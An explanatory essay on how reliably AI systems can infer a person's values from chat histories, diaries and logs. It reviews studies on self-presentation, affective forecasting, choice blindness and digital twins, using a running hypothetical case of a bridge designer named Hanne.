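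The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100. Insightfulness is how useful the whole conversation is for understanding the person's values, and confidence is how much evidence there is for one particular rating. Together they determine how much the rating counts:

weight = [(1 − α) + α × insightfulness / 100] × confidence / 100

Koo and colleagues set α to 0.80. If two ratings have equal confidence, one from a conversation with the highest possible insightfulness then counts five times as much as one from a conversation with the lowest. The final score for a value is the weighted average:

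score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

Suppose Hanne has two conversations with her sister. In one, they talk for an hour about how to look after their father. In the other, her sister asks her to take over on Saturday, and Hanne replies that she can't because she has drawings to finish. The model might rate her benevolence like this:

| | Talk about their father's care | Exchange about Saturday |
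|---|---|---|
| Rating | 5 | 2 |
| Insightfulness | 90 | 20 |
| Confidence | 80 | 50 |
| Weight | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.736 | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.18 |

Her score is (0.736 × 5 + 0.18 × 2) / (0.736 + 0.18), or about 4.4, while a plain average would be 3.5. The weighting usefully keeps dozens of messages about parking from outweighing the few that reveal something. But the instructions describe the top of the insightfulness scale as "introspective", which favours conversations where people talk about themselves and so have the most opportunity to manage the impression they make. The short exchange about Saturday, which involved a real choice between her father and her work, counts for about a quarter as much as the talk.

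### How well the profiles fit

Eighteen people uploaded 79 chat histories, which the software divided into 5,869 conversations. Koo and colleagues first tested whether they could use value profiles to distinguish each participant's relationships. They built a profile of each relationship from 70% of its conversations, then matched held-back conversations to the relationship with the most similar profile, using only the value ratings. The matches were correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing, and were better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants.

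A single conversation is very little evidence, and some of a person's friendships are presumably much alike, so an error rate above 60% is less poor than it sounds. A more serious problem is that the method may detect the subject of a chat more than its audience. One participant expressed achievement values strongly in a Discord group, which he explained was for speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible). Anyone in that group would probably score high on achievement. It would be more informative to compare how someone discusses the same subject with different people, such as how Hanne describes her father's progress to her sister and to her manager.

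Koo and colleagues also tested whether participants saw the same differences in themselves. Before looking at their profiles, each participant answered up to ten questions about whether they showed more of a certain value towards one person or group than another. Excluding neutral answers, participants chose the same direction as the system in 71.2% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

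The software chose these questions from the largest differences it found for each participant, so the figure doesn't apply to differences in general. Koo and colleagues argue that people judge small differences in how they come across poorly, so a disagreement about one wouldn't show whether the person or the system was wrong. That is reasonable, but choosing the largest differences means that 71.2% is probably near the best the system can do. Some of the agreement may also come from common knowledge. Most people would guess, without reading any messages, that a student shows more achievement to an advisor than to an old school friend.

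Koo and colleagues also checked the ratings against Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values tended to rise together (an average correlation of 0.26), while opposite values tended to move in opposite directions (−0.17). This supports the ratings less than it seems to, because the instructions describe the model as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it may have reproduced the circular pattern from the theory.

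Participants could open the conversations behind each score, and some found mistakes. The model had given one man a low rating for universalism because of a joke he made to his mother. Other conversations were missing. One man texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important, so his messages would make his father seem a minor figure in his life. Hanne's father has trouble with words and she sees him in person, so her messages to him might contain little more than times and train platforms.

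### Noise, or parts of a person?

The differences between a person's profiles have at least two possible explanations. The person may have one set of values, with the audience adding noise that a system should average away. Or each relationship may show some of what the person values, in which case an average would throw away information. A simple equation separates the two:

rating in one conversation = general level + relationship's part + error

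The matching test is evidence that the relationship's part is not close to zero, as it would be if the audience only added noise, because random error in old conversations wouldn't help to identify new ones. But the relationship's part could be real and still have little to do with values. Hanne may defer to a client because of her role, just as one participant in the study expressed more power in a group project he led and more benevolence in one where he was an ordinary member.

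Better evidence would come from choices that require Hanne to give something up. If a single profile of her values, averaged across all her relationships, predicted her decisions about clients, her sister and her father as well as separate profiles did, one set of values would be enough. The separate profiles would be useful if they predicted choices that the average got wrong, especially choices the other person would never find out about. Suppose Hanne is scrupulous about agreements in her messages to a client. If she also keeps to an agreed detail that the client will never inspect, keeping her word matters to her at work. If she drops the detail once nobody is checking, her messages mainly reflected what she wanted the client to see.

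The interviews give some support to both explanations. One participant said his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire profile, he thought because it covered so much of his life. That fits the idea that a person has a single set of values, which a system can infer more accurately with more evidence. Another participant thought the values that stayed constant described her, while those that varied described how she treats different people. Her division agrees with Schwartz's definition of a value as something that guides a person across situations. But if Hanne is patient only with her father, her patience would be just a way of treating him under this division, even though she might consider it the best thing about herself.

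Koo and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't automatically treat what people express as a noisy measurement of an underlying trait. If Hanne's assistant averages over all her messages, the people she writes to most, probably her clients, have the most influence on the result. Keeping a separate profile for each audience avoids that, but it doesn't determine which profile should count when a client meeting at half past five also affects her family.

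### What people withhold from a recorder

Several people in the pilot sessions for Value Faces admitted withholding conversations they considered too sensitive, even after learning that the researchers would not keep the text. Someone who knows in advance that they will be recorded can avoid saying anything sensitive in the first place.

*I, Robot?* (2025) describes how logging changed what its lead author said. He types what he wants to say in face-to-face conversation, and for seven months he used an app that logged every message so that he could train a language model to write like him. Within two weeks, without having decided to, he was avoiding swearing, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. He sometimes held back a joke with close friends because he thought, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." When he wanted to complain about a neighbour, he switched to his old notes app,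 which kept no such log.

A filter for offensive language later removed 269 of the log's 19,764 messages, but the number of remarks he never typed is unknown. A system that learned his values from the remaining messages would probably overestimate how much he cares about politeness, and it might miss his dispute with his neighbour. This is one man's account, and he had an unusual reason for caution, because the finished model would suggest words for him to say to other people.

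Some people are more open with software than with other people. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI systems for improving health habits, included a diary mode. Participants said they told it more than they would normally be comfortable telling other people, including about overwork, anxiety and the death of a relative. They mostly said this was because it didn't judge them, and one mentioned things she "wouldn't want to bother" her friends with.

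The two accounts are compatible if what people write depends mostly on what they expect to happen to their words. The man with the logging app expected a model to repeat his words, while the diarists saw no social consequences and felt in control. A researcher could test this by giving people the same diary app and telling only some of them that it will later write messages on their behalf. Openness also creates bias. If people tell software about worries they keep from their friends, a system that reads only those entries will overestimate how worrying their lives are.

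### Behaving for a learning system

People also change their behavior when they know a system will learn from it or judge it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their decisions in ways that would teach it to make fair ones, whether or not they stood to benefit.

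Treiman and colleagues conclude that human behaviour is not the unbiased training data that developers assume. For value learning, though, the changed behaviour could be the better evidence. Someone who refuses an unfair offer in order to teach a machine may be showing which principle they want it to follow, and an assistant needs to know that as well as what they usually do. But it is unclear whether participants were thinking this way, since the researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

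Participants who had trained the AI kept to their new behaviour when they played again, even though they knew their answers would no longer train anything. If Hanne started leaving work at six partly so that her assistant would learn to protect her evenings, she might still be doing it months later out of habit. The log would then accurately record a routine that the logging had helped to create.

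People assessed by an AI adjust how they present themselves to suit what they think it will favor. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college places. In one, people who thought an AI would assess them rated their own approach to tasks as more analytical (5.85 out of 7) than did people who expected a human assessor (5.60) or no assessment. The evidence indicates that they believed an AI would give more weight to analysis than to intuition. The shift is small, and applicants have a strong reason to impress that a diarist usually lacks. But the effect depends on what the writer believes about AI, so a system can't avoid it just by having no preference for analysis.

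Some authors now write with AI readers in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* says that one of their aims is to help AIs model them in enough detail to simulate them later. A diarist with that aim would have an unusually strong motive to write as the person they would like to be, because that is the version that would survive in the simulation.

### When the journal writes back

Journaling software can also rewrite what a person has written. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, using a therapeutic technique that replaces self-critical thoughts with more constructive ones. Its instructions included aligning the writer's actions with their values and goals. Participants rated both versions on five-point scales:

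| | Average change after the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Negative emotions | −0.61 |
| Text fits the person they aspire to be | +0.61 |
| Text fits the person they are now | −1.29 |
| Text feels like their own | −1.93 |

The study had no comparison group, so some of the relief may have come from writing the original account or from the passing of time. The loss of ownership is larger and easier to attribute to the rewriting. One participant said GPT-4o had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Others liked the new version, and one said it sounded like a promise to act when read aloud.

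In another rewrite, the writer commits to embracing their "unique identity and values". The participant objected to the word "commit", saying "Committing is hard". If a system later found the sentence in this person's journal, written in the first person and correctly dated, it would treat it as strong evidence that they value self-direction, even though GPT-4o had added the commitment. Keeping the original and the writer's edits alongside the rewrite would prevent this mistake. The edits would also be useful evidence, because each one marks a place where the person rejected a description of themselves.

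Software can also influence what a person writes next without changing earlier entries. *Monitoring students' well-being through journal analysis*, the plan for a study in which software reads students' journals and sends them feedback, discusses tools that look for topics a writer hasn't connected. If a student writes about sports and about nature but never together, such a tool could suggest an outdoor sport. If she then took up trail running and filled the next month's entries with hills and weather, a system reading the journal would conclude that she loves nature. It could be right, but without a record of the suggestion, it couldn't tell how much she had loved nature beforehand.

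## Do people know what they want well enough to write it down?

Suppose Hanne writes in her diary, "I want to move to the coast." No software has suggested it to her, and she isn't writing for a reader. A learning system would rarely get a clearer statement of what someone wants. But Hanne may be wrong about what living by the sea would be like, or about why she wants to live there. She might also have written something different if she had sat down with another question in mind. Psychologists have evidence for each of these problems, though they disagree about how serious the first one is.

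### Miswanting

Affective forecasting is predicting how a future event will make one feel. In *Miswanting*, Gilbert and Wilson (2006) treat an ordinary want as this kind of forecast. Someone who wants a doughnut, for example, is predicting that eating it will make them feel better. People miswant when they get what they wanted and it doesn't please them as they expected.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues compared forecasts with experience for several major events. They asked students who had never been through a breakup how happy they would be in general two months after one, and compared the answers with how happy students whose relationship had ended within the past two months said they were. They did the same with university teachers before and after decisions on tenure (a permanent post), and with voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas.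 Everyone rated happiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Event | Forecast happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Own candidate lost, a month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate won, a month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |

Bad events seem to have made people much less unhappy than they expected. Their forecasts for good events were more accurate, and the small errors about a new relationship and an election win could easily be due to chance.

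Gilbert and colleagues point out a weakness in the first two comparisons. Students who have never had a breakup may be the ones who would take it hardest, so the others' experience is a poor check on their forecasts. Only seven of the teachers who replied had been refused tenure in the past five years. The election study avoids the first problem, because the same people made the forecast and lived through the result, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters by phone.

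*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes the impact bias, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly they will react to events and how long the reaction will last. One cause is focalism: people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. When Hanne imagines the coast, she pictures the sea but not the dentist, the school run and the drainage emails, which would still be part of her life there. Another cause is that people don't foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news. *Immune Neglect*, by Gilbert and colleagues, compares this ability to an immune system that people overlook.

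The Texas voters are an example of this process. Supporters of the losing candidate rated the winner, George W. Bush, at 2.93 out of 7 before the election and at 3.60 a month after it, an increase they had not predicted. His actions as governor could not explain it, because he had not yet taken office. A system that read these voters' diaries would find that they had come to like Bush more. It might infer that their political values had shifted, when they may only have been adjusting to a result they could not change.

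### Does the question cause the error?

The voters predicted how happy they would be "in general" after an election they had just been asked to imagine. A month later, someone phoned and asked how happy they were in general, without mentioning the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people interpret the two questions differently. They take the forecast to be about how they will feel when they think of the election, but when they report their happiness, they may be thinking about something unrelated.

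Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students before and after Barack Obama's victory in 2008. Obama's supporters forecast almost the same happiness on a nine-point scale whether asked how they would feel in general (7.43) or about the result (7.50). Students reported their actual feelings a few days after the election. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.30 with how they felt in general and 0.89 with how they felt about Obama's election. In a second study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

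The 0.89 correlation is partly due to people knowing which candidate they supported. Obama's supporters expected to be happy and John McCain's expected to be miserable. That difference alone would probably produce a correlation above 0.5, even if nobody could predict their feelings more precisely, but 0.89 is well above that.

Levine and colleagues also did a meta-analysis of earlier research and found the same pattern. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues then redid the analysis with the recommended exclusions and recoding, and reported that the pattern remained.

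Another experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) studied the same 2008 election and asked about the result itself both before and after the vote, which should have removed the misunderstanding. McCain's supporters expected to rate their happiness about an Obama win at 1.89 out of 9, but a week after the election they rated it at 2.73. They had overestimated their distress even about the event itself, though by less than one point. Levine and colleagues found no such error among McCain's supporters, but they asked within three days of the election. The extra days to get used to the result may explain the difference.

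The most recent evidence comes from *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), in which 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then were prompted nine times during that day to report how they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated their good feelings by about 3 points and their bad feelings by about 6. When they forecast a whole week, they overestimated their bad feelings by 16 points. They could tell better days from worse ones, but only roughly. When someone forecast 10 points more good feeling than usual, they felt about 2.6 points more.

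In a second study, 69 people named the thing they were least looking forward to each morning and rated it that evening. They overestimated how bad it would make them feel by an average of 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people predict their feelings reasonably accurately in everyday life. But these events were mild, averaging 1.71 for bad feelings, where 1 means none at all, so large errors were unlikely.

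Researchers have also looked for errors in how people predict their feelings. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles. People sometimes underestimate their reactions too. *Bias in Predicted and Remembered Emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2018) describes people who predicted how they would feel if their relationship ended. Those who did split up were more distressed than they had predicted if they reported their feelings on Valentine's Day, but less distressed than predicted if they reported them a week earlier.

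If Hanne writes that she is dreading tomorrow's design review, a system can reasonably predict that she will have a worse day than usual. It should give much less weight to her forecast of how she would feel over several years in a town where she has never lived.

How a person feels about an event also reveals more about their values than their general mood does. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday mood was the same as before, but they felt intense sadness, fear and anger when asked about the attacks. A system that had only their mood reports would infer that the attacks had hardly mattered to them.

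### A promotion that disappoints

Suppose Hanne's firm offers to make her head of her department. She writes that she will finally feel successful, takes the job, and six months later writes that she is no happier than before. Her disappointment has at least three possible explanations, so it does not by itself show that achievement matters less to her than she thought.

She may have been delighted with the promotion for three weeks and then got used to it. In that case it still gave her what she valued, but she was wrong about how long the pleasure would last. Or the job may consist of budgets and staff rotas, when she wanted to be excellent at designing bridges. Then she still values the same thing and was wrong about how to get it. Or she may have got exactly the recognition she had imagined and found that she didn't care about it. Only this third possibility gives her much reason to doubt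 the value itself.

What she does next would help tell them apart. If she asks to go back to design work and takes on the hardest bridge in the office, the promotion was probably a poor way to get something she still cares about. If she stops entering competitions and doesn't mind when a rival wins one, the value may have weakened, or she may never have held it as strongly as she thought.

Even an exaggerated forecast can be evidence of a value. The 2018 review by Levine and colleagues reports an experiment in which researchers led some people to overestimate their future feelings more than others did, and those people tried harder to pass a memory test. Hanne may tell herself that the promotion will change her life to get herself through the application. If so, her forecast is fairly good evidence that she cares about getting the job, even though it is a poor guide to how she will feel.

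### Why experience doesn't correct the forecast

By middle age, people have had many chances to compare what they expected with what they got. One reason they learn so little from this is that they misremember their experiences as closer to what they had predicted. Meyvis and colleagues cite research on supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 2000 election. These supporters greatly overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, and later remembered feeling roughly as they had predicted.

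Meyvis and colleagues found that people can also misremember their forecasts. A week after the 2008 election, they asked McCain's supporters to recall how they had predicted they would feel. The supporters remembered a forecast of 2.44, but their real forecast was 1.89 and their actual feeling was 2.73. They had been wrong by 0.84 points but remembered being wrong by 0.29, about a third of the real error. Whether people misremember the forecast or the feeling, they see little error to learn from. In another experiment, in which people ate sweets, reminding them of their real forecasts led them to adjust the next one.

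A dated diary entry can serve as that reminder. If Hanne wrote in March that a new kitchen would make the evenings bearable, the sentence will still be there in November, however she remembers it. But somebody has to reread the entry, and Robert Shields, for example, never reread his diary.

People can also rely on general beliefs instead of memory. *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* (Schwarz and Xu, 2011) describes research on whether an expensive car is nicer to drive. Students predicted how strongly drivers would feel a list of positive emotions, on a scale from 0 to 6. University staff reported how they usually felt while driving their own car, or how they had felt on that day's commute. A separate group recalled the last time they had driven just for fun. The drivers' figures are estimates for cars worth as much as the two models.

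| | BMW | Ford Escort |
|---|---|---|
| Students' prediction | 4.53 | 1.91 |
| How drivers "usually" feel | 4.99 | 3.38 |
| How they felt on today's commute | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| How they felt when last driving for fun | 4.83 | 3.97 |

The BMW was rated much more enjoyable both in predictions and in memories of how driving "usually" feels. On the actual commute, the car's value was not reliably connected to how people felt. Schwarz and Xu explain that a car affects a driver's mood when the driver is thinking about it, and that commuters mostly think about something else. Part of the contrast may come from question order, because people who described their usual feelings had just named their car, while the others named it afterwards. But that fits the explanation, since naming the car would also bring it to mind.

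Diaries contain many sentences about how things usually are. If Hanne writes "I love our Sundays by the sea", she may be consulting her idea of those Sundays rather than remembering a particular one. An entry like "Cold, Dad tired, nice chips" is better evidence of how last Sunday felt. But the general sentence may be better evidence of what she values, because an idea of how her Sundays should be is close to a value. A system would be wrong to estimate her enjoyment from the general sentence, or to conclude from a dull Sunday that the outings don't matter to her.

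### Wanting without liking

Gilbert and Wilson's account of wanting doesn't fit everything Hanne does. At eleven at night she opens her email again, and she doesn't enjoy it. If someone asked her beforehand whether she would enjoy it, she would correctly say no, but she opens it anyway.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain behaviour like this differently. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), they argued that the brain produces wanting and liking by partly separate processes. By "wanting" they mean a pull towards a reward, often set off by a cue, which need not involve a conscious goal, and by "liking" the pleasure of getting it. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would not seek out food, even if they starved. But when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as ordinary rats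 do, which Berridge uses as a measure of pleasure. Conversely, mice bred to have extra dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no sign of liking it more.

Robinson and Berridge developed incentive-sensitization theory to explain addiction, in which people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less. The theory is much harder to apply to a bridge designer who checks email late. Laptop logs don't measure dopamine, and the designer could also be acting out of habit, duty or fear of a client.

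The distinction still matters for reading a log, because how often someone does something is much weaker evidence that they enjoy or value it than that they feel drawn to it. A system that counted Hanne's actions would find that she checks her email late at night about as regularly as she helps her father with his speech exercises. If it added her answers to phone prompts, it would find that she enjoys neither. The two activities would look alike to the system, although she would gladly give up only the late-night email.

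The system could learn more from what happens when the cue disappears. Suppose Hanne starts charging her phone in the kitchen. If the late checks stop and she doesn't miss them, she was probably checking mostly because the phone was on the bedside table. If she gets out of bed and walks to the kitchen to check it, she has a stronger reason, which might be a value or fear. When she is away from home, she phones her father and does the exercises with him over the line, even though nothing in a hotel room prompts her to.

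### Reasons for choices nobody made

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how far to trust the reasons people give for their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

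Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. Even including suspicions they reported afterwards, they detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by naming a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. These explanations were about as confident and detailed as those they gave for real choices. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

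People can also miss changes to their stated moral opinions, which matter more to them than a choice between two strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a survey of moral opinions, then used a hidden strip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers, and 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

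This is more worrying for a system that learns values from written reasons, because the experiments show that people can give a fluent, sincere explanation after the fact that fits whatever they believe they chose. When Hanne writes that she took the late meeting because the client was in trouble, her confidence is little evidence that this was her reason. An entry about the client's trouble from before the meeting came up would be better evidence. The experiments don't show that people have no moral views. Many participants noticed a reversal, and someone who mildly agrees with an abstract principle about surveillance may have no firm view to contradict when the wording is reversed.

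### The posters

Giving reasons for a choice can also change it. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Timothy Wilson and colleagues let women students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were reproductions of paintings by artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, and others were humorous pictures. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of these students, 36% chose a humorous poster, compared with 5% of those who wrote no reasons. When the researchers phoned about three weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

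Wilson and colleagues think that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to match. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat than what is good about a Monet. The experiment was small and the stakes were low, so it doesn't show that people should choose homes or careers without thinking. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that explaining an attitude changed it mainly when people knew little about what they were judging. Hanne's written reasons for preferring one bridge design are therefore probably more reliable than her reasons for preferring one seaside town.

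Something similar can happen to values. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as Truisms*, asked people to analyse why they held certain values and found that their ratings of those values changed afterwards. They suggest that people accept many values without having worked out arguments for them. This is a problem for reflective endorsement, because considering a value may change how important it seems. If Hanne spends an evening listing reasons for caring about her father and comes up with surprisingly few, she may just have trouble putting them into words. A system that then lowered its estimate of how much she cares would repeat the mistake made with the posters.

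### Preferences made on request

These results support a broader view that people often construct a preference when asked for one instead of recalling one they already have. The classic evidence comes from gambling. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another offers a 10% chance of winning $90, so both pay $9 on average. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found that people faced with pairs like this often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to start from the size of the prize when setting a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

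If people had fixed preferences, choosing between options and pricing them should both reveal those preferences. Because the two methods give different results, a system can't treat either as a direct measure of what a person wants. An app that asked Hanne what share of her salary she would give up to live by the sea might rank towns differently from one that let her choose between them.

The view has limits, because in one experiment an irrelevant number changed how much people offered for goods but mostly didn't change which goods they valued more. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as if it were a price, then bid for goods such as wine and computer accessories. Students with high numbers bid far more than students with low ones. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the better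 of two wines, and more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. The effect on amounts may be fragile, because Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another experiment from the same paper and found a much smaller effect.

People seem to make up their preferences on the spot most when the options are unfamiliar, the difference between them is small, or the answer has to be a number. Values ought to be steadier, since by definition they guide a person in many situations, but people's answers still depend somewhat on how researchers ask. Israeli students' scores on two of Schwartz's questionnaires agreed moderately, which suggests that the students were not making everything up on the spot, but that neither set of scores was exact. A system would do better to rely on an ordering of values that holds across several ways of asking than on any single score.

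### "I want to move to the coast"

Hanne's sentence in February contains a want, a forecast and at least one possible value. The want is the pull she felt that evening, when it was raining and she had come home late. The forecast, which she doesn't write down, is presumably that she would feel better living there than she does now. The value behind the want could be almost any in Schwartz's circle. She might want the freedom to arrange her own days (self-direction), a sea swim every morning (hedonism), a landscape to protect (universalism), a house to impress her colleagues (power), or clean air and quiet streets for her children (benevolence or security). It could also be none of these, if she mainly wants to get away from her office.

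The sentence can't separate these explanations, but later entries might:

| What Hanne writes later | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing more about the coast once the weather improves | A passing want |
| "They've agreed to Fridays at home", and the coast disappears from the diary | She wanted control over her time, and the coast was one means to it |
| "Looked at a place by the lake, ten minutes from Dad. Perfect." | She wanted water to swim in, close to her family |
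| "The lake house is lovely but who would ever visit?" | Company or status matters more than the water |
| "Two weeks there in November. Rained throughout. Didn't want to leave." | Her forecast survived a fair test |

These are only suggestions. Hanne may stop mentioning the coast because she has given up hope of it. Choice blindness is a reason to trust what she does about the lake house more than her explanation.

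An assistant could also help her test the forecast before she sells her house. Burge (2026), in *The hedonic expectancy gap*, proposes a procedure for people who put off a change in their health habits because they expect it to feel unpleasant. The person records a forecast, tries a small version of the change and rates it immediately:

gap = experienced pleasantness − forecast pleasantness

Burge offers no data, but the steps make sense given what Meyvis and colleagues found, because a forecast with a fixed date can't drift. Suppose Hanne forecasts 8 out of 10 for mornings by the sea, rents a cottage for a fortnight in November, and rates them 6 on average. The gap of −2 means she expected too much, but if her mornings at home average 4, the coast is still better than where she is. The decision therefore depends on comparing the two places, not on her forecasting error.

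A fortnight can't include everything that would matter. The children would not have changed schools, Hanne would not have had time to get used to the view, and her father would have managed without her for only two weeks. Suppose that in May his therapist says he will need another year of regular sessions near his home, and Hanne writes, "So no coast for now, obviously." She may still want to move as much as she did in February, and her forecast may have been right. But she has given up the move for now without treating it as a decision, which is better evidence of how she ranks the sea and her father than anything she had written about either.

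## Do digital twins and griefbots show that a system has learned someone's values?

Most of the systems described so far try to turn Hanne's values into words or scores. A developer could instead build a digital twin, a model that behaves as she would. If the twin gave up the house by the sea when her father needed another year of sessions, it would seem to have learned how she ranks the two, even though nobody had written the ranking down. A griefbot is a chatbot that uses a dead person's records to converse in their manner. Both can be very lifelike, but the resemblance may have little to do with the person's values.

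### Two proposals for copying a person

*Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposes that a thousand volunteers each wear a small camera for about 14 hours a day for five years, which comes to 25,550 hours per person. The essay estimates the total cost at about $1.4 million, more than half of it for storage. A model would then learn to predict what each volunteer does next from everything they have recorded so far.

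The essay argues for video over text because text doesn't show most of the thinking behind it. Writers revise their work, leave out their inner dialogue and draw on years of experience that the reader can't see. Video would at least show what someone saw and heard before they acted.

The essay also argues that the method would be fairly safe. A model that copied people faithfully would have their values, so it would be no worse than they are. It would start with roughly human intelligence, and its developers could choose whom to copy. The essay concedes that a camera doesn't record inner thoughts, and that a model could reproduce a volunteer's behaviour without thinking as the volunteer does. The model might then act differently from the volunteer in a situation unlike any in the recordings. According to the essay, so much video should make this unlikely, but it offers no test.

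In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes a model that would emulate one user's personality, values and preferences and do most of that user's work. It would train on the user's emails, chat logs and other writing, and keep updating its weights as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Several versions of the model would run side by side. When their predictions of what the user would want differed, the system would prompt the user for an answer, then train on it to avoid repeating the question.

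Gwern doesn't think this would solve the general problem of giving AI good values. The model's values could still drift, though too slowly to matter much within one lifetime, and the model would always need to ask questions. No public test could show that the approach worked, because only the user can judge whether an answer is "what I would have said---but better". Gwern planned to try a prototype on his own writing in the summer of 2026.

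Current chatbots imitate Gwern badly even though millions of his words are available to them. He blames the training that gives every user the same helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes Psych-201, a benchmark researchers used to show that the later stages of a model's training make it match human behaviour less well, and that telling a finished chatbot to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

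The two proposals differ on which evidence is worth collecting. Gwern expects lifelogs to be useful mainly for getting a model started, because daily life is predictable and people rarely do unusual things or examine their preferences. Hanne's 25,550 hours would include hundreds of bath times and perhaps one decision about the coast. A few odd questions might reveal more, but Gwern's method depends on answers that people may make up when asked.

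Both proposals also have to deal with the habits a copy would inherit. A model that predicted Hanne perfectly would open her email at eleven at night, a habit she would pay to break. The video essay accepts such flaws in exchange for a model no worse than a person. Gwern wants the model to do better than its user, but imitation can't supply the standard for "better", so the system has to learn which of Hanne's habits to leave out by asking her and using her corrections.

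A system that copies a person's wants can also get wrong who they are for. Hanne wants to be at home with her children. A faithful copy of her might want to be at home with them itself, but she needs an assistant that wants her to be there.

### What "85% as accurate" means

The best-known test on living people appears in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, completed a personality questionnaire, and played games for real money. A language model read each person's interview and answered the same questions as that person. Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again.

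The researchers needed the second round because people don't always agree with themselves. They divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = model's match with the person's answers ÷ person's match with their own answers two weeks later

Suppose Hanne answers 150 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answers to 120 of them (80%). Her digital twin matches 102 of her original answers (68%). Dividing the twin's 68% by Hanne's own 80% gives a normalised accuracy of 85%, the average that Park and colleagues reported in 2024.

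A program that knew nothing about Hanne and always gave the most popular answer might match 90 of her 150 answers, for a normalised accuracy of 75%. The twin matched only 12 more. It would have needed 30 more to match Hanne as consistently as she matched herself, so it covered 40% of that distance, not the 85% that its normalised accuracy might suggest.

Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. The real figures allow the same calculation:

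| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance from popular answers to self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Covering half the distance with a single conversation is a real achievement, and demographic facts such as age, sex and politics can't explain it. The twins given interviews and survey answers also agreed more often with their own person (73%) than with a model that had no information about anyone (64%). Twins given only demographic facts agreed more often with the no-information model than with their own person.

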